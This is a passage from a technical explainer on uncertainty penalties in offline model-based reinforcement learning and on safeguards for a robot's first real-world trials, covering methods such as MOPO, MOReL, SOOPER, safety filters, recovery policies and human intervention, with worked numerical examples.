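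Nobody can compute G without knowing the real dynamics, so the theory replaces it with an upper bound, c·u. The Simulation Lemma uses one worst-case error for a whole set of pairs, whereas here each pair has its own. If u is never smaller than the true error in the transition probabilities and λ equals γc, the penalised return is never higher than the real one. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's real return is at least

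(real return of π) − 2λ·(total uncertainty of π)

for every policy π, including the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator earns 80 with a total uncertainty of 0.05 and λ is 99, the learned policy earns at least 80 − 9.9 = 70.1.

The theory requires a λ of 99 when rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, because c is then 1/(1 − γ) = 100. At that setting, an estimated error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, almost the largest possible reward for a step. Yu and colleagues therefore let the user choose λ. They advise a larger value if u underestimates the true error and a smaller one if u greatly overestimates it.

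### How an ensemble estimates uncertainty

A single neural network gives a prediction for any input, even one unlike its training data. Engineers therefore often train an *ensemble*, several networks that start from different random settings and are usually trained on different random samples of the same recordings. Where data are plentiful, fitting them makes the networks' predictions similar. Elsewhere the predictions can differ, so their spread can serve as u.

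The table shows invented predictions by five networks for a robot's forward speed, in metres per second, after a familiar command and an unfamiliar one.

| Command | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.014 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.10, 0.90, 0.50, −0.20, 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The mean is the same in both cases, so a planner that uses only the mean cannot distinguish them. With λ = 1 and the standard deviation as u, the penalty for the unfamiliar command is about 36 times as large.

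MOPO uses a different estimate. Each of its networks predicts the next state and the amount of random variation around it, and u is the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that methods of this type typically use disagreement, which measures epistemic uncertainty. Because MOPO's estimate measures random variation, it could keep penalising a helicopter for flying in gusty weather even after thousands of recorded flights. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only the noise estimate, and that later researchers used several alternatives in MOPO.

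With its sign reversed, the same term becomes an exploration bonus, which sends a robot towards unfamiliar states to collect data there.

### Ending the rollout

*MOReL* (2020) stops a simulated rollout when it leaves the known region. The program adds an artificial state called HALT, which has no way out, and changes the model as follows:

- **If u(s, a) is at or below a threshold,** the model predicts the next state and the reward as usual.
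- **If u(s, a) is above the threshold,** the next state is HALT and the reward is −κ, a large negative number.

In theory, a pair counts as known if the model's prediction for it is close to the truth, but the program cannot check this. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a practical version that uses the largest distance between the next states that any two networks predict. With a threshold of 0.3, the familiar command in the table counts as known because its predictions differ by at most 0.04. The unfamiliar command's predictions differ by as much as 1.4, so it leads to HALT. The exploitation policy in E3 relied on a similar state, but that state gave no reward instead of a negative one.

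Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over this hard limit, because the policy can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. For example, a 100-step route might earn 1 point per step and cross an unfamiliar patch for three steps, each with an uncertainty of 2. With λ at 1, the route still scores 94. If those three steps exceed the threshold, MOReL ends the rollout at the first of them, which leaves out the 90 points the route might earn beyond the patch. Ending the rollout there can be safer, because a robot can fall down a flight of stairs in three steps, and under the gradual penalty a high enough predicted reward can outweigh any risk.

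The size of the final penalty also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in the same way but gives zero reward in the final state. This discourages the policy from leaving the states the data cover only if it would have received more reward by continuing. If the remaining steps would have negative rewards, the policy does best by leaving those states to end the rollout.

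### Staying close to the demonstrator

Other penalties do not need a dynamics model. BRAC, a family of algorithms that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, charges for a difference between the policy's choice of actions in a state and the demonstrator's. In simplified form, the score for each state becomes

r(s, a) − αD(π, π_B),

where π is the learned policy, π_B is the demonstrator's, and α plays the role of λ. One choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a | s)/π_B(a | s)) over the actions the learned policy takes.

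If the demonstrator steers left 90% of the time and right 10%, a policy that always steers left has a divergence of 0.11. A policy that steers right 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.76, and one that brakes, which the demonstrator never did, has an infinite divergence. BEAR, another algorithm in the comparison, is designed only to keep the policy to actions the demonstrator sometimes took, so it could in principle allow steering right every time.

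Such penalties work well when the recordings show one way to do the task, but they limit what the robot can discover. Yu and colleagues compared the approaches on simulated walking and hopping robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In this selection from their twelve tests, "no penalty" means the algorithm that MOPO builds on.

| Robot and recordings | Copying the data | No penalty | MOPO | BRAC |
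|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, one half-trained policy | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 81.3 |
| Hopper, everything recorded during training | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 0.9 |
| Half-cheetah, half the data from an expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 45.3 |
| Hopper, half the data from an expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 0.8 |

MOPO scored higher than the version without a penalty in 11 of the 12 tests, although scores varied a lot between runs. The exception is the last row, where simple copying scored far higher than both. Yu and colleagues suspect that recordings with little variety in their actions make it hard to learn a model that generalises. An engineer with a few good, similar demonstrations may therefore do better to use an action penalty or simply copy the demonstrations.

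Like a copied policy, an action penalty offers little help once the robot leaves the recorded states. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* instead measures how far the robot is from any recorded state. Its algorithm, PI-SRL, keeps a memory of states s₁, s₂ and so on, each with the action taken there, and defines the risk of a state s as

0 if the distance to the nearest stored state is below θ, and 1 otherwise.

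PI-SRL adds small random changes to the demonstrated actions and hands control back to the original behaviour when the risk is 1. It uses straight-line distance between states, so the choice of units matters. If θ is 2 and a recorded state has a tilt of 5 degrees and a speed of 1 metre per second, a state with a tilt of 8 degrees at the same speed is unknown, because the distance is 3. If tilt is measured in radians instead, the distance is about 0.05 and the state is known. García and Fernández, who developed PI-SRL, acknowledge that this distance does not suit many problems, and they used it only on tasks where it had already worked.

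Density estimates refine the idea because density is high only where many recordings lie close together, so one stray recording does not make everything around it count as familiar. SAVED, or Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations, plans a few steps at a time and requires each plan to end in a region dense with states from which the robot has already completed the task. A *Lyapunov density model* covers a longer horizon. It scores an action by the lowest density the robot would have to pass through afterwards, even if it did its best to stay among the recorded states. A robot running towards a wall may be in a well-recorded state now, but its actions score poorly if it can no longer brake without leaving the recorded states.

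### RWM-U on a quadruped and a humanoid

MOPO's tests all took place in simulation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied MOPO's penalty to two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They believe theirs is the first demonstration of this kind of learning on full-scale tasks with a physical robot.

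Their world model, RWM-U, represents ANYmal's state with 45 numbers, including its speed, tilt, joint angles and joint torques. It takes the last 32 states and actions as input and is trained to predict eight steps ahead, with each prediction feeding into the next. Five output networks share one base network, and the variance of their predictions gives u. A policy then practises in 4,096 imagined copies of the robot for 100 steps at a time, or two seconds of walking, with λ set to 1.0. Li and colleagues call the combination MOPO-PPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

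In simulated tests on both legged robots and a Franka arm that had to reach a target, MOPO-PPO did better overall than four alternatives. The recordings came from random policies, half-trained policies, experts, or all stages of training. Recordings from all stages gave MOPO-PPO its highest rewards, comparable to the rewards from expert recordings. CQL, which learns without a dynamics model and deliberately keeps its value estimates low, did well on the arm but poorly on walking, as did the original MOPO, which uses a different policy optimiser. The two versions without a penalty led to collisions and falls in the walking tasks.

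For the real-world tests, the team mixed simulated recordings with data from the physical robot. A program drove ANYmal within a rectangular boundary by drawing random speed commands, predicting where each would take the robot, and rejecting those that would cross the boundary. About an hour of driving produced 200,000 transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next. The table gives ANYmal's normalised performance on hardware.

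| Training | Performance |
|---|---|
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 |
| MOPO-PPO, 1 million simulated transitions | 0.82 |
| MOPO-PPO, 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| MOPO-PPO, 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| MOPO-PPO, 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 |

The best mixture beat the policy that had collected the data, so the penalty did not limit the robot to copying that policy. Its lead over ordinary simulator training is small relative to the reported variation of 0.03. Adding more real data worsened the result and made failures more frequent. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the real recordings, which contain few of the risky moments that teach a model to recognise failure. The 200,000 transitions they describe collecting do not account for the two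 mixtures with more real data.

The penalty weight, λ, had a large effect on both robots. With λ at 0.2, the policy had high imagined rewards, but on hardware its gait was unstable and the robot often collided with things. With λ at 2.0, the robot stood still or made small, useless movements. Only the middle setting of 1.0 produced stable walking. The team found this out by running the bad policies on the hardware, including the one at 0.2, which could have damaged the robot.

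### Right order, wrong size

A useful u must be larger where the model's errors are larger. Li and colleagues show that disagreement rises with the error along a predicted walk. But errors grow along almost any rollout, so a simple step counter would rise too. Singh audited the published RWM-U model on 20 stretches of simulated walking and found that disagreement ranked the errors better than the step number did from eight steps on. At 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

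The disagreement in RWM-U greatly underestimated the model's errors. In a well-calibrated model, about 68% of errors are smaller than one predicted standard deviation, but at step 100 only 4.6% of RWM-U's errors were. To cover 68% of the errors, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at the first step and by 31 at step 100. If an engineer sets λ so that the penalty is right for the first step, the penalty at step 100 is nearly five times too small. No single λ can correct this, and a policy often drifts away from the data in the later steps.

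Singh traces part of the problem to how the five networks are built and run. They share 89% of their parameters, so they make many of the same mistakes. After each step, the program also feeds the average of their predictions back to all five, which removes the disagreement that would otherwise build up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. These results all come from simulated recordings of one robot trotting on flat ground, and the published model may have been trained on those recordings.

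### Disagreement between simulators

An engineer who starts from simulation can get a similar signal without training an ensemble. *SPiDR* (2025) runs the same state and action in several versions of a simulator, with different friction or motor strength for example, and measures how much the predicted next states differ. It adds this disagreement to the safety cost:

c(s, a) + λu(s, a).

The policy then has to keep the increased cost within its safety budget. SOOPER, a method for trials on the real robot, also adds its penalty to the safety cost.

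Ordinary domain randomisation averages over the simulators, which can hide a failure in one of them. If a simulated car stops before a wall in nine of ten versions and hits it in the tenth, it averages 0.1 collisions per episode, which just meets a budget of 0.1. If the real car behaves like the tenth version, it crashes every time. The simulators predict different positions for the car after it brakes, so adding the penalty to the average pushes the total over the budget, and the policy has to slow down.

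In SPiDR's comparisons between simulators, ordinary randomisation underestimated the safety cost in every test task. Randomising the car's throttle over a much wider range still did not make the policy transfer safely. A wider range can add as many easy versions of the simulator as hard ones, which would leave the average safety cost about the same.

### Choosing λ without risking the robot

A value of λ taken from another paper is of little use unless that paper defines u the same way. Li and colleagues' formula defines u as a variance, but Singh found that their published code computes a standard deviation, which the first author confirmed was intended. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is 0.01, so an engineer who followed the formula with λ at 1.0 would apply a tenth of the intended penalty.

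An engineer can also use the held-out recordings that test a world model to find a rough lower limit for λ, by comparing predicted returns with real ones. If the model predicts a return of 10 with a total uncertainty of 1 and the robot earned 9.5, λ has to be at least 0.5 to keep the penalised prediction from being too high. If the model predicts 14 with an uncertainty of 6 and the robot earned 9, λ has to be at least about 0.83, which also covers the first recording. The test has to run for as many steps as the policy will practise in the model, because a one-step test of RWM-U would have missed most of the problem.

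A policy that already works sets an upper limit on λ. If a known walking policy earns 1 point per step in the model with an average uncertainty of 0.3, walking scores below zero for any λ above 3.3. At λ = 4, a hundred steps of good walking score −20, while falling over at once scores only −0.2 because a fall ends the episode. Singh saw this happen in a world model whose networks disagreed more than RWM-U's. During training, the imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one because the policy had learned to end each episode immediately. Singh attributes part of the failure to two mistakes in the design of that model. A separate penalty for falling would make ending the episode early less attractive, but an uncertainty penalty that outweighs the reward for good walking is a sign that the model or λ needs changing.

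If the disagreement grows too slowly along a rollout, the engineer can multiply it by a different number at each step. Singh fitted such multipliers to nine episodes and tested them on a tenth episode. For the published model, they brought the share of errors inside one standard deviation to within ten percentage points of the target. Large errors were still more common than predicted. At 100 steps, two standard deviations covered 84% of errors instead of the expected 95%.

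The engineer can then train policies with several values between the two limits and test them, without risk of damage, in a physics simulator not used for training. Counting falls is not enough to choose between the policies, because a policy can avoid falling by standing still. In one of Singh's experiments, the policies from the two most badly damaged world models did this, and they ranked third and fourth out of nine on the original measure of reward. Singh then introduced a score for following the speed commands, on which standing still earned 0.069 and a good walking policy earned 0.942.

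None of this shows how the robot will behave where every available model is wrong in the same way. For the first real trial, it seems sensible to use the largest λ that still gives useful movement in the separate simulator, and to reduce it only if the robot is needlessly cautious.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Every design so far treats a lack of data as a warning sign. PI-SRL explicitly assumes that the robot neither suffers nor causes damage in any known state, so all damaging states are unknown. It also allows that many unknown states are harmless. The table shows the effect of an uncertainty penalty in each case.

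| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Many recordings | Steady walking: no penalty, and none needed | A fall recorded a thousand times: no penalty, though one is needed |
| Few or no recordings | A safe new gait: a penalty, so the robot misses an improvement | An unseen collision: a penalty, which protects the robot |

PI-SRL's assumption is reasonable if a careful expert made all the recordings, but it no longer holds once the data include failures, such as SimDist's simulated mistakes. A model trained on a thousand falls predicts the next one confidently, so u is small and the policy is not penalised for uncertainty. The engineer therefore needs a separate safety penalty for falling. Leaving falls out of the data would not help. Singh's rebuilt models, which were trained without falls, predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases when given the true history of a robot about to fall within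 a fifth of a second.

A dangerous state can also look familiar. The ripple that trapped the rover Opportunity looked ordinary, so a measure of distance or density based on appearance would not have flagged it. Disagreement between models would probably have missed it too, because networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake. Similarly, simulators that all model the floor as rigid will give similar wrong predictions of how a robot walks on foam.

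One response is to make the ensemble's members more independent. Singh trained five complete networks separately, and they were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps as networks with a shared base, but still far too confident. Mixing different kinds of model, such as a physics simulator and a neural network, might catch more errors, but it cannot catch those caused by something missing from the state that all the models use, such as the strain on a helicopter's rotor head. Yu and colleagues themselves warn that without reliable uncertainty estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

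Penalties can also keep a robot from becoming better than its teacher if λ is large enough. ANYmal could at least stand still, but a helicopter cannot. A moderate penalty leaves some room for improvement. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, and changed the reward so that it had to jump while running. The best recorded episode earned 1,809 points under the new reward, while MOPO reached 4,017 with a penalty and 2,971 without one. On a second task, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees to its recorded direction. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recording and only 14 for the version without a penalty. BRAC and BEAR did not clearly exceed the best recording on either task.

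These gains depend on recordings with some variety. Both data sets contained everything the robot had done while it learned to run, including its early failures. Few owners of an expensive robot would collect such data on hardware. Li and colleagues recommend using simulation for risky movements and real recordings to correct the simulator's physics.

Researchers have also tried to do without a fixed penalty. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* trains the policy and the world model against each other, so that the policy has to perform well even when the model changes to make its task harder. An unfamiliar action is then penalised only as far as the model can worsen its predicted outcome, so a harmless one may be penalised very little. The paper reports leading results on twelve simulated movement tasks with added noise and on three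 tasks in controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. On a robot, the engineer would still have to decide how far the model may change, which is much like choosing λ.

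## Running the first trials on the real robot

An uncertainty penalty affects the policy only during training. The finished policy is usually a neural network that does not compute the penalty. If the robot slips into a state unlike those in training, the network still outputs a command, and the penalty cannot stop that command from reaching the motors.

A robot that is still learning varies its actions at random to find better ones. If the variation follows a bell curve, about one command in 370 differs from the intended one by more than three standard deviations. At 60 commands a second, this happens roughly every six seconds. The first real trials therefore need protection that works while the robot moves.

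### Limits and safety filters

The simplest protection is a limit on where the robot may go. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an arm to insert a USB plug into a port about 15 cm away. The arm could move up to 3 cm to either side of its starting position, 16 cm down and 1 cm up, and could turn only about half a degree. A program can enforce such limits by cutting back any command that would take the arm past them.

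The port lies inside the box, so the box does not prevent the arm from pressing too hard against the port. Preventing this requires a force limit, which stops the arm when the measured force passes a threshold. But a force limit responds only after contact, which may be too late to keep a wine glass from breaking.

A safety filter checks each command before the robot carries it out. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a neural network estimates whether each proposed action is safe. The filter leaves the action unchanged if the network rates it as safe, and otherwise searches for the closest action that the network does rate as safe. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. One of the designs in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) is simpler and switches to a fallback policy as soon as it predicts a violation. Replacing an action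 with a similar one disturbs the task less, but engineers can test a fixed fallback in advance.

The policy should train with the filter in place. *FAITH* (2026) found that a policy trained without the filter earned less reward, because it had not adapted to the corrections, and was also slightly less safe. *SAFTER* (2026) found that policies trained with a filter still performed well after it was switched off. An engineer can repeat this test in simulation before the first real trial. If the policy crashes without its filter, its safety on the real robot will depend on the filter being right every time.

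Sometimes no action avoids all harm. The humanoid robot in *FAITH* keeps its balance when someone pushes it gently, but after a hard push it lets itself fall and protects its head and hands. To program such a choice, engineers have to rank the harms on their list.

### How SOOPER decides when to switch

A filter also needs a rule for deciding how much risk is too much. SOOPER, short for Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL, bases its rule on a safety budget. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe the following procedure:

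1. The engineers obtain a cautious fallback policy. They can train it in simulation with SPiDR's penalty for disagreement between simulators, or on recordings with MOPO's uncertainty penalty.
2. The program trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the robot's motion, and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty σ.
3. Before each action, it estimates the future safety cost Q if the robot takes the learning policy's proposed action now and follows the fallback from then on. Each future step contributes c + λσ, its safety cost plus the uncertainty penalty.
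4. The robot takes the proposed action only if C + γᵗ·Q < d. Otherwise it takes the fallback's action.
5. After each episode, the program updates the model with the new data, trains the learning policy further inside it and starts again.

Here C is the discounted safety cost so far in the episode, t is the number of steps taken, γ is the discount factor and d is the budget. Suppose d is 5, C is 3 and γᵗ has fallen to 0.5. With γ at 0.99, γᵗ reaches 0.5 after 69 steps, or a little over a second at 60 steps a second.

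| Predicted future cost Q | Calculation | Who controls the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | Learning policy |
| 4 | 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.0 | Fallback |
| 5 | 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 | Fallback |

The formula on the project page for an earlier version leaves out the factor γᵗ. Without it, the fallback would take over in all three cases, because even the smallest total would be 6.

The rule checks whether the fallback could still finish the episode within the budget if the robot took one more action first. If so, the learning policy may take that action, even if it leads to a state that the fallback would avoid. The program repeats the check at every step, so the learning policy can regain control.

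The policy being trained must also learn that triggering the fallback is a disadvantage. Inside the model, the program ends an imagined rollout whenever the fallback would take over, and gives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would still earn. For example, if the fallback would earn 40 from that point and a wider turn that never triggers it would earn 60, the policy learns to make the wider turn. In simulated tests, the fallback took over less often as training went on. A version that did not end these rollouts continued to incur high safety costs.

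SOOPER uses the uncertainty σ in two opposite ways. It adds σ to the predicted safety cost, which makes the fallback take over earlier. It adds σ to the learning policy's reward during training in the model, as an exploration bonus. The robot explores as far as the budget allows, and the new data reduce σ in the areas it explored, so it can go further in later episodes. Without the bonus, it might settle for the best behaviour among those already predicted to be safe.

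The fallback does not have to be good at the task, but learning is faster if it is. Wendl and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task by halving the radius of the target. A hand-written fallback that only braked kept the robot within its budget, but learning was slower than with a fallback that could already reach the larger target. Policies that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

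### What the guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected safety cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. This limits the average, so the actual cost in a single episode can still exceed the budget.

The most important assumption is that the fallback is already safe, meaning that it meets the budget under every version of the dynamics that the initial data or the simulator's known error allows. The assumption also limits the fallback's future cost from every state, because the learning policy may hand over control in a state the fallback would never have reached by itself. For example, a fallback that learned to steer a car at walking pace may be unable to recover from a skid.

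The proof also requires the model's uncertainty to be well calibrated. For every state and action, the true next state (apart from random noise) must lie within a known multiple of σ of the prediction. Singh's audit of RWM-U found a model whose uncertainty was far too small, and a similar error would make the switch unreliable. In the example above, if the model predicts a future cost of 3 but the true cost is 8, the learning policy stays in control even though the expected total is 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.

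The theorem also requires that small changes in state or action change the dynamics and the safety cost only by a limited, known amount. Hard contact breaks this condition. In the team's race-car test, the safety cost jumps from zero to the car's kinetic energy at the edge of an obstacle, so the theorem does not strictly apply there.

The proof also assumes Gaussian noise that is independent between steps, but this seems less critical. In simulation, SOOPER still met its budgets when the team added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1.

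### The race-car experiment

The real test used a fast remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and in the motion-capture system that tracked the car made the task harder. The fallback came from a simulator based on hand-written physics. The team ran the whole learning process five times, each with a different random seed.

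By the end of training, the car earned about twice the reward of the fallback policy, and the reported safety cost stayed within the budget throughout. The team then repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on 25,000 steps (roughly ten minutes) of real driving. The car again improved and met its budget.

The car could hit tyres and still meet the budget. The safety cost was the car's kinetic energy while it was touching a tyre, plus 1 for every step outside the arena. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a contact at half the speed adds a quarter as much. This measure suits soft tyres, but if a person were in the arena, the engineers would have to prohibit contact altogether. The published curves average the five runs, and five successful runs are weak evidence about rare accidents.

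Still, the car improved on the real track and ended with a safe policy, and the team also measured how safely it drove while learning, which many robot-learning studies do not report.

### Testing a policy on several models before it runs

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that doesn't use a switch. Before each episode, the program draws several possible dynamics models and looks for a policy whose predicted safety cost is within the budget in every one of them. Suppose five models predict costs of 8, 10, 9, 12 and 18, and the budget is 15. The program rejects the policy because the fifth prediction is over the budget, even though the average, 11.4, is within it.

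The theory requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, and subtracts a margin from the budget to cover the remaining difference. If a random model had an independent 20% chance of being close enough on each of the race car's seven state variables, only about 1 in 78,000 models would be close on all seven. The program would have to draw about 234,000 models to have a 95% chance of including one. It used 30 in the simulated experiments closest to the theory and five on the real car. Vignola and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply to the neural-network version used on the car.

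They used the same type of car as the SOOPER team, again with 25,000 earlier real steps, and ran 75 episodes for each of three seeds. The budget of 15 allowed minor contact with the tyres. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that checked only the average prediction had higher safety costs. In simulated comparisons that included SOOPER, the method kept within its budgets and earned more reward than the safe alternatives. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent test of SOOPER.

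Checking the policy in advance avoids sudden changes of control and may be less cautious than adding a penalty at every step. But the method has no way to intervene during an episode if all the models are wrong, so an engineer would have to add a filter or an emergency stop. Like SOOPER, the method also needs an initial policy known to be safe.

### A recovery policy trained on failures

A fallback can take control briefly and then hand it back to the learning policy. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains a *recovery policy* that moves the robot away from a predicted failure so that the learning policy can continue. The paper focuses on failures that a person has to fix, such as broken glass or an object pushed out of reach.

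The method needs three sets of demonstrations: one of the task, one of escapes from situations close to failure, and one of failures. A world model learns from the first and third sets to predict the chance of failure over the next few steps. If the predicted chances for three steps are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.045 + 0.162 = 0.217. This exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the recovery policy takes over. The team keeps the world model and the recovery policy fixed during the real trials because there are too few new failures to retrain them reliably.

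To test the method, they built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table shows the average number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of learning. It also shows the results when they replaced the world model with a simpler risk estimate, or the recovery policy with a planner.

| Task | Failure | Full method | Simpler risk estimate | Planner for recovery |
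|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | Puck leaves the workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | Ball leaves the workspace | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | Fragile object hits a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | Arm or object hits a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The full method reduced failure episodes by an average of 43.6% compared with the same learning algorithm without protection. Looking ahead and practising recovery both helped, especially with the rolling ball. But hundreds or thousands of failures remained, and 1,915 collisions would be unacceptable with a real vase.

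The real experiments were much shorter, with 50 training episodes for each task. A Franka arm pushed an object behind a wall, pushed another past a moving obstacle and kicked a ball on uneven turf. Failures fell by 73.1% on average compared with the unprotected algorithm. The hardware comparison counts failed steps, so a ball that stays out of bounds for ten steps may count more than one that is out for two.

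Li, Lei and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3% on average during training. The unprotected algorithm improved by about 15% on the same tasks, although it started lower, and it ended slightly ahead on the fragile object. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the method reduces failures than that it speeds up learning.

A person spent 30 to 60 minutes per task preparing the demonstrations. To record failures, the operator steered the arm into them, which is possible only if the failures do little damage or the engineers can stage them with harmless objects. In its theory, the team assumes that the recovery policy chooses a safe action with high probability in every state. Even if the policy succeeds in 95% of emergencies, it has only a 36% chance of handling 20 in a row.

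Unlike SOOPER, the method has no uncertainty term, so the world model may wrongly predict that a new kind of failure is safe, and the recovery policy then never takes over. Extra demonstrations help only with failures that someone has thought to record.

### Rules from a single demonstration

Liu and colleagues use geometry instead of a learned prediction of risk. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the position of the robot's hand with a section of one demonstrated path. The section moves forward along the path as the episode continues. If the hand is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the section, and that point is not behind the hand, a motion planner brings the hand back to within 5 mm of the point.

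A second rule detects when the robot is stuck. The program finds the point on the whole path nearest to the robot and compares it with the point that was nearest 20 steps earlier. If the two are less than 5 mm apart and the robot is in the part of the path where it makes contact, the arm returns to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration. The demonstrated path keeps clear of obstacles, so following it also tends to avoid collisions.

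AutoSERL succeeded 50 times out of 50 on each of its six tasks, which included inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer. Training took between 8 and 45 minutes. The team reports success and training time but not the number of collisions or the forces involved, so the results are better evidence of efficient learning than of safety.

When they removed the recovery rule in one test but kept the rule that guides the hand towards the path, the robot learned less well than with neither rule. The guiding rule sometimes brought the hand close to a stuck position, and without the recovery rule the robot had no way out. Engineers who add safety rules one by one should therefore test the combination they intend to use.

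Geometric rules are easy to inspect, and a distance of 2 cm means the same in a familiar state as in a new one. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single path provides too little information when a task can fail in many ways.

### Human correction

The AutoSERL rules imitate what people do in HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator watches the robot learn and takes over when it is stuck or in danger. The program adds the corrected movements to its training data. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, HIL-SERL needed 6 to 70 minutes of training to reach 50 successes in 50 attempts. It learned to insert a USB plug faster than AutoSERL, but was equally fast on two tasks and slower on the three hanging tasks.

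People can recognise dangers that nobody programmed the robot to detect, but they may intervene for other reasons. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot. They tended to step in when progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections. Supervisors who wait for a stall may not step in when a robot is about to hit something at speed. Even if an operator reacts within a quarter of a second, a robot that receives 60 commands a second carries out 15 of them first.

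A human takeover can itself cause problems. *ROVE* (2026) cites work on robot hands that jumped abruptly when the operator's pose didn't match the robot's. The operator's controls should therefore start from the robot's current position, and the speed limit should apply to human commands too.

Too much help can also slow learning. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator responds to a severe deviation by letting the robot explore within its safety boundaries until the episode runs out of time. If five episodes in a row fail, the operator performs the whole task once as a new demonstration. This procedure works only if the boundaries prevent damage without the operator's help.

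A program can take over some of the routine corrections. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five real tasks, with a success rate 8.6% higher on average. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps a human override as a separate safety layer. It seems sensible to divide the work similarly, using automatic limits for fast, predictable dangers and a person for unexpected ones.

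### Relaxing the limits

None of these papers gives a complete order for relaxing limits, but their assumptions suggest one:

1. Run the fallback alone, at low speed in a small workspace, with a person ready to stop the robot. Compare the measured safety cost with the predicted one.
2. Start the fallback from difficult states that the learning policy may reach, such as the middle of a turn.
3. Let the learning policy act in short episodes, with the switch active and without random variation in its actions.
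4. Add random variation, and then longer episodes.
5. Enlarge the workspace in small steps, and update the model with data from each new area.
6. Raise the speed and force limits last.

The first two steps test the assumption that SOOPER depends on most, before the learning policy has any control. Increases in speed come late because doubling the speed quadruples the energy of a collision. Changing one limit at a time shows which change caused a problem, and the robot can then return to the last setting that worked.

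Limits that prevent irreversible harm should stay in place throughout. AutoSERL switches off all its interventions after one successful episode that needed fewer than ten of them. This helped the robot learn to open a drawer, a task on which it performed worse when the guidance never stopped. But that rule is for guidance, and one success doesn't justify removing a force limit or an emergency stop.

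### When to stop

The trials should stop at once if the robot causes or narrowly avoids an irreversible event. They should also stop if the safety cost repeatedly exceeds the pessimistic prediction, particularly while the fallback is in control. That would mean either the fallback is less safe than the engineers believed or the model is overconfident, and either way the switch to the fallback is no longer reliable.

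Another warning sign is the fallback taking over more and more often, since SOOPER's interventions became rarer as it learned. The policy may be getting worse, but the cause may also be a worn joint or a slower sensor, so the engineers should inspect the robot before retraining anything.

Sometimes the operator has to end the episode rather than correct the robot. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), the operator triggers an emergency reset when the robot is in a dangerous state or a deadlock that no correction can resolve. The program records a failure and the robot starts again. If the same situation requires a reset several times, the engineers should stop the trials and find the cause.

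Trials can also stop when more of them would wear out the robot without improving the model much. The method of Vignola and colleagues requires each new policy to visit states whose total uncertainty meets a set minimum. When no policy can do this within the safety budget, the program stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy it has found.

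## Correcting the model with data from the real robot

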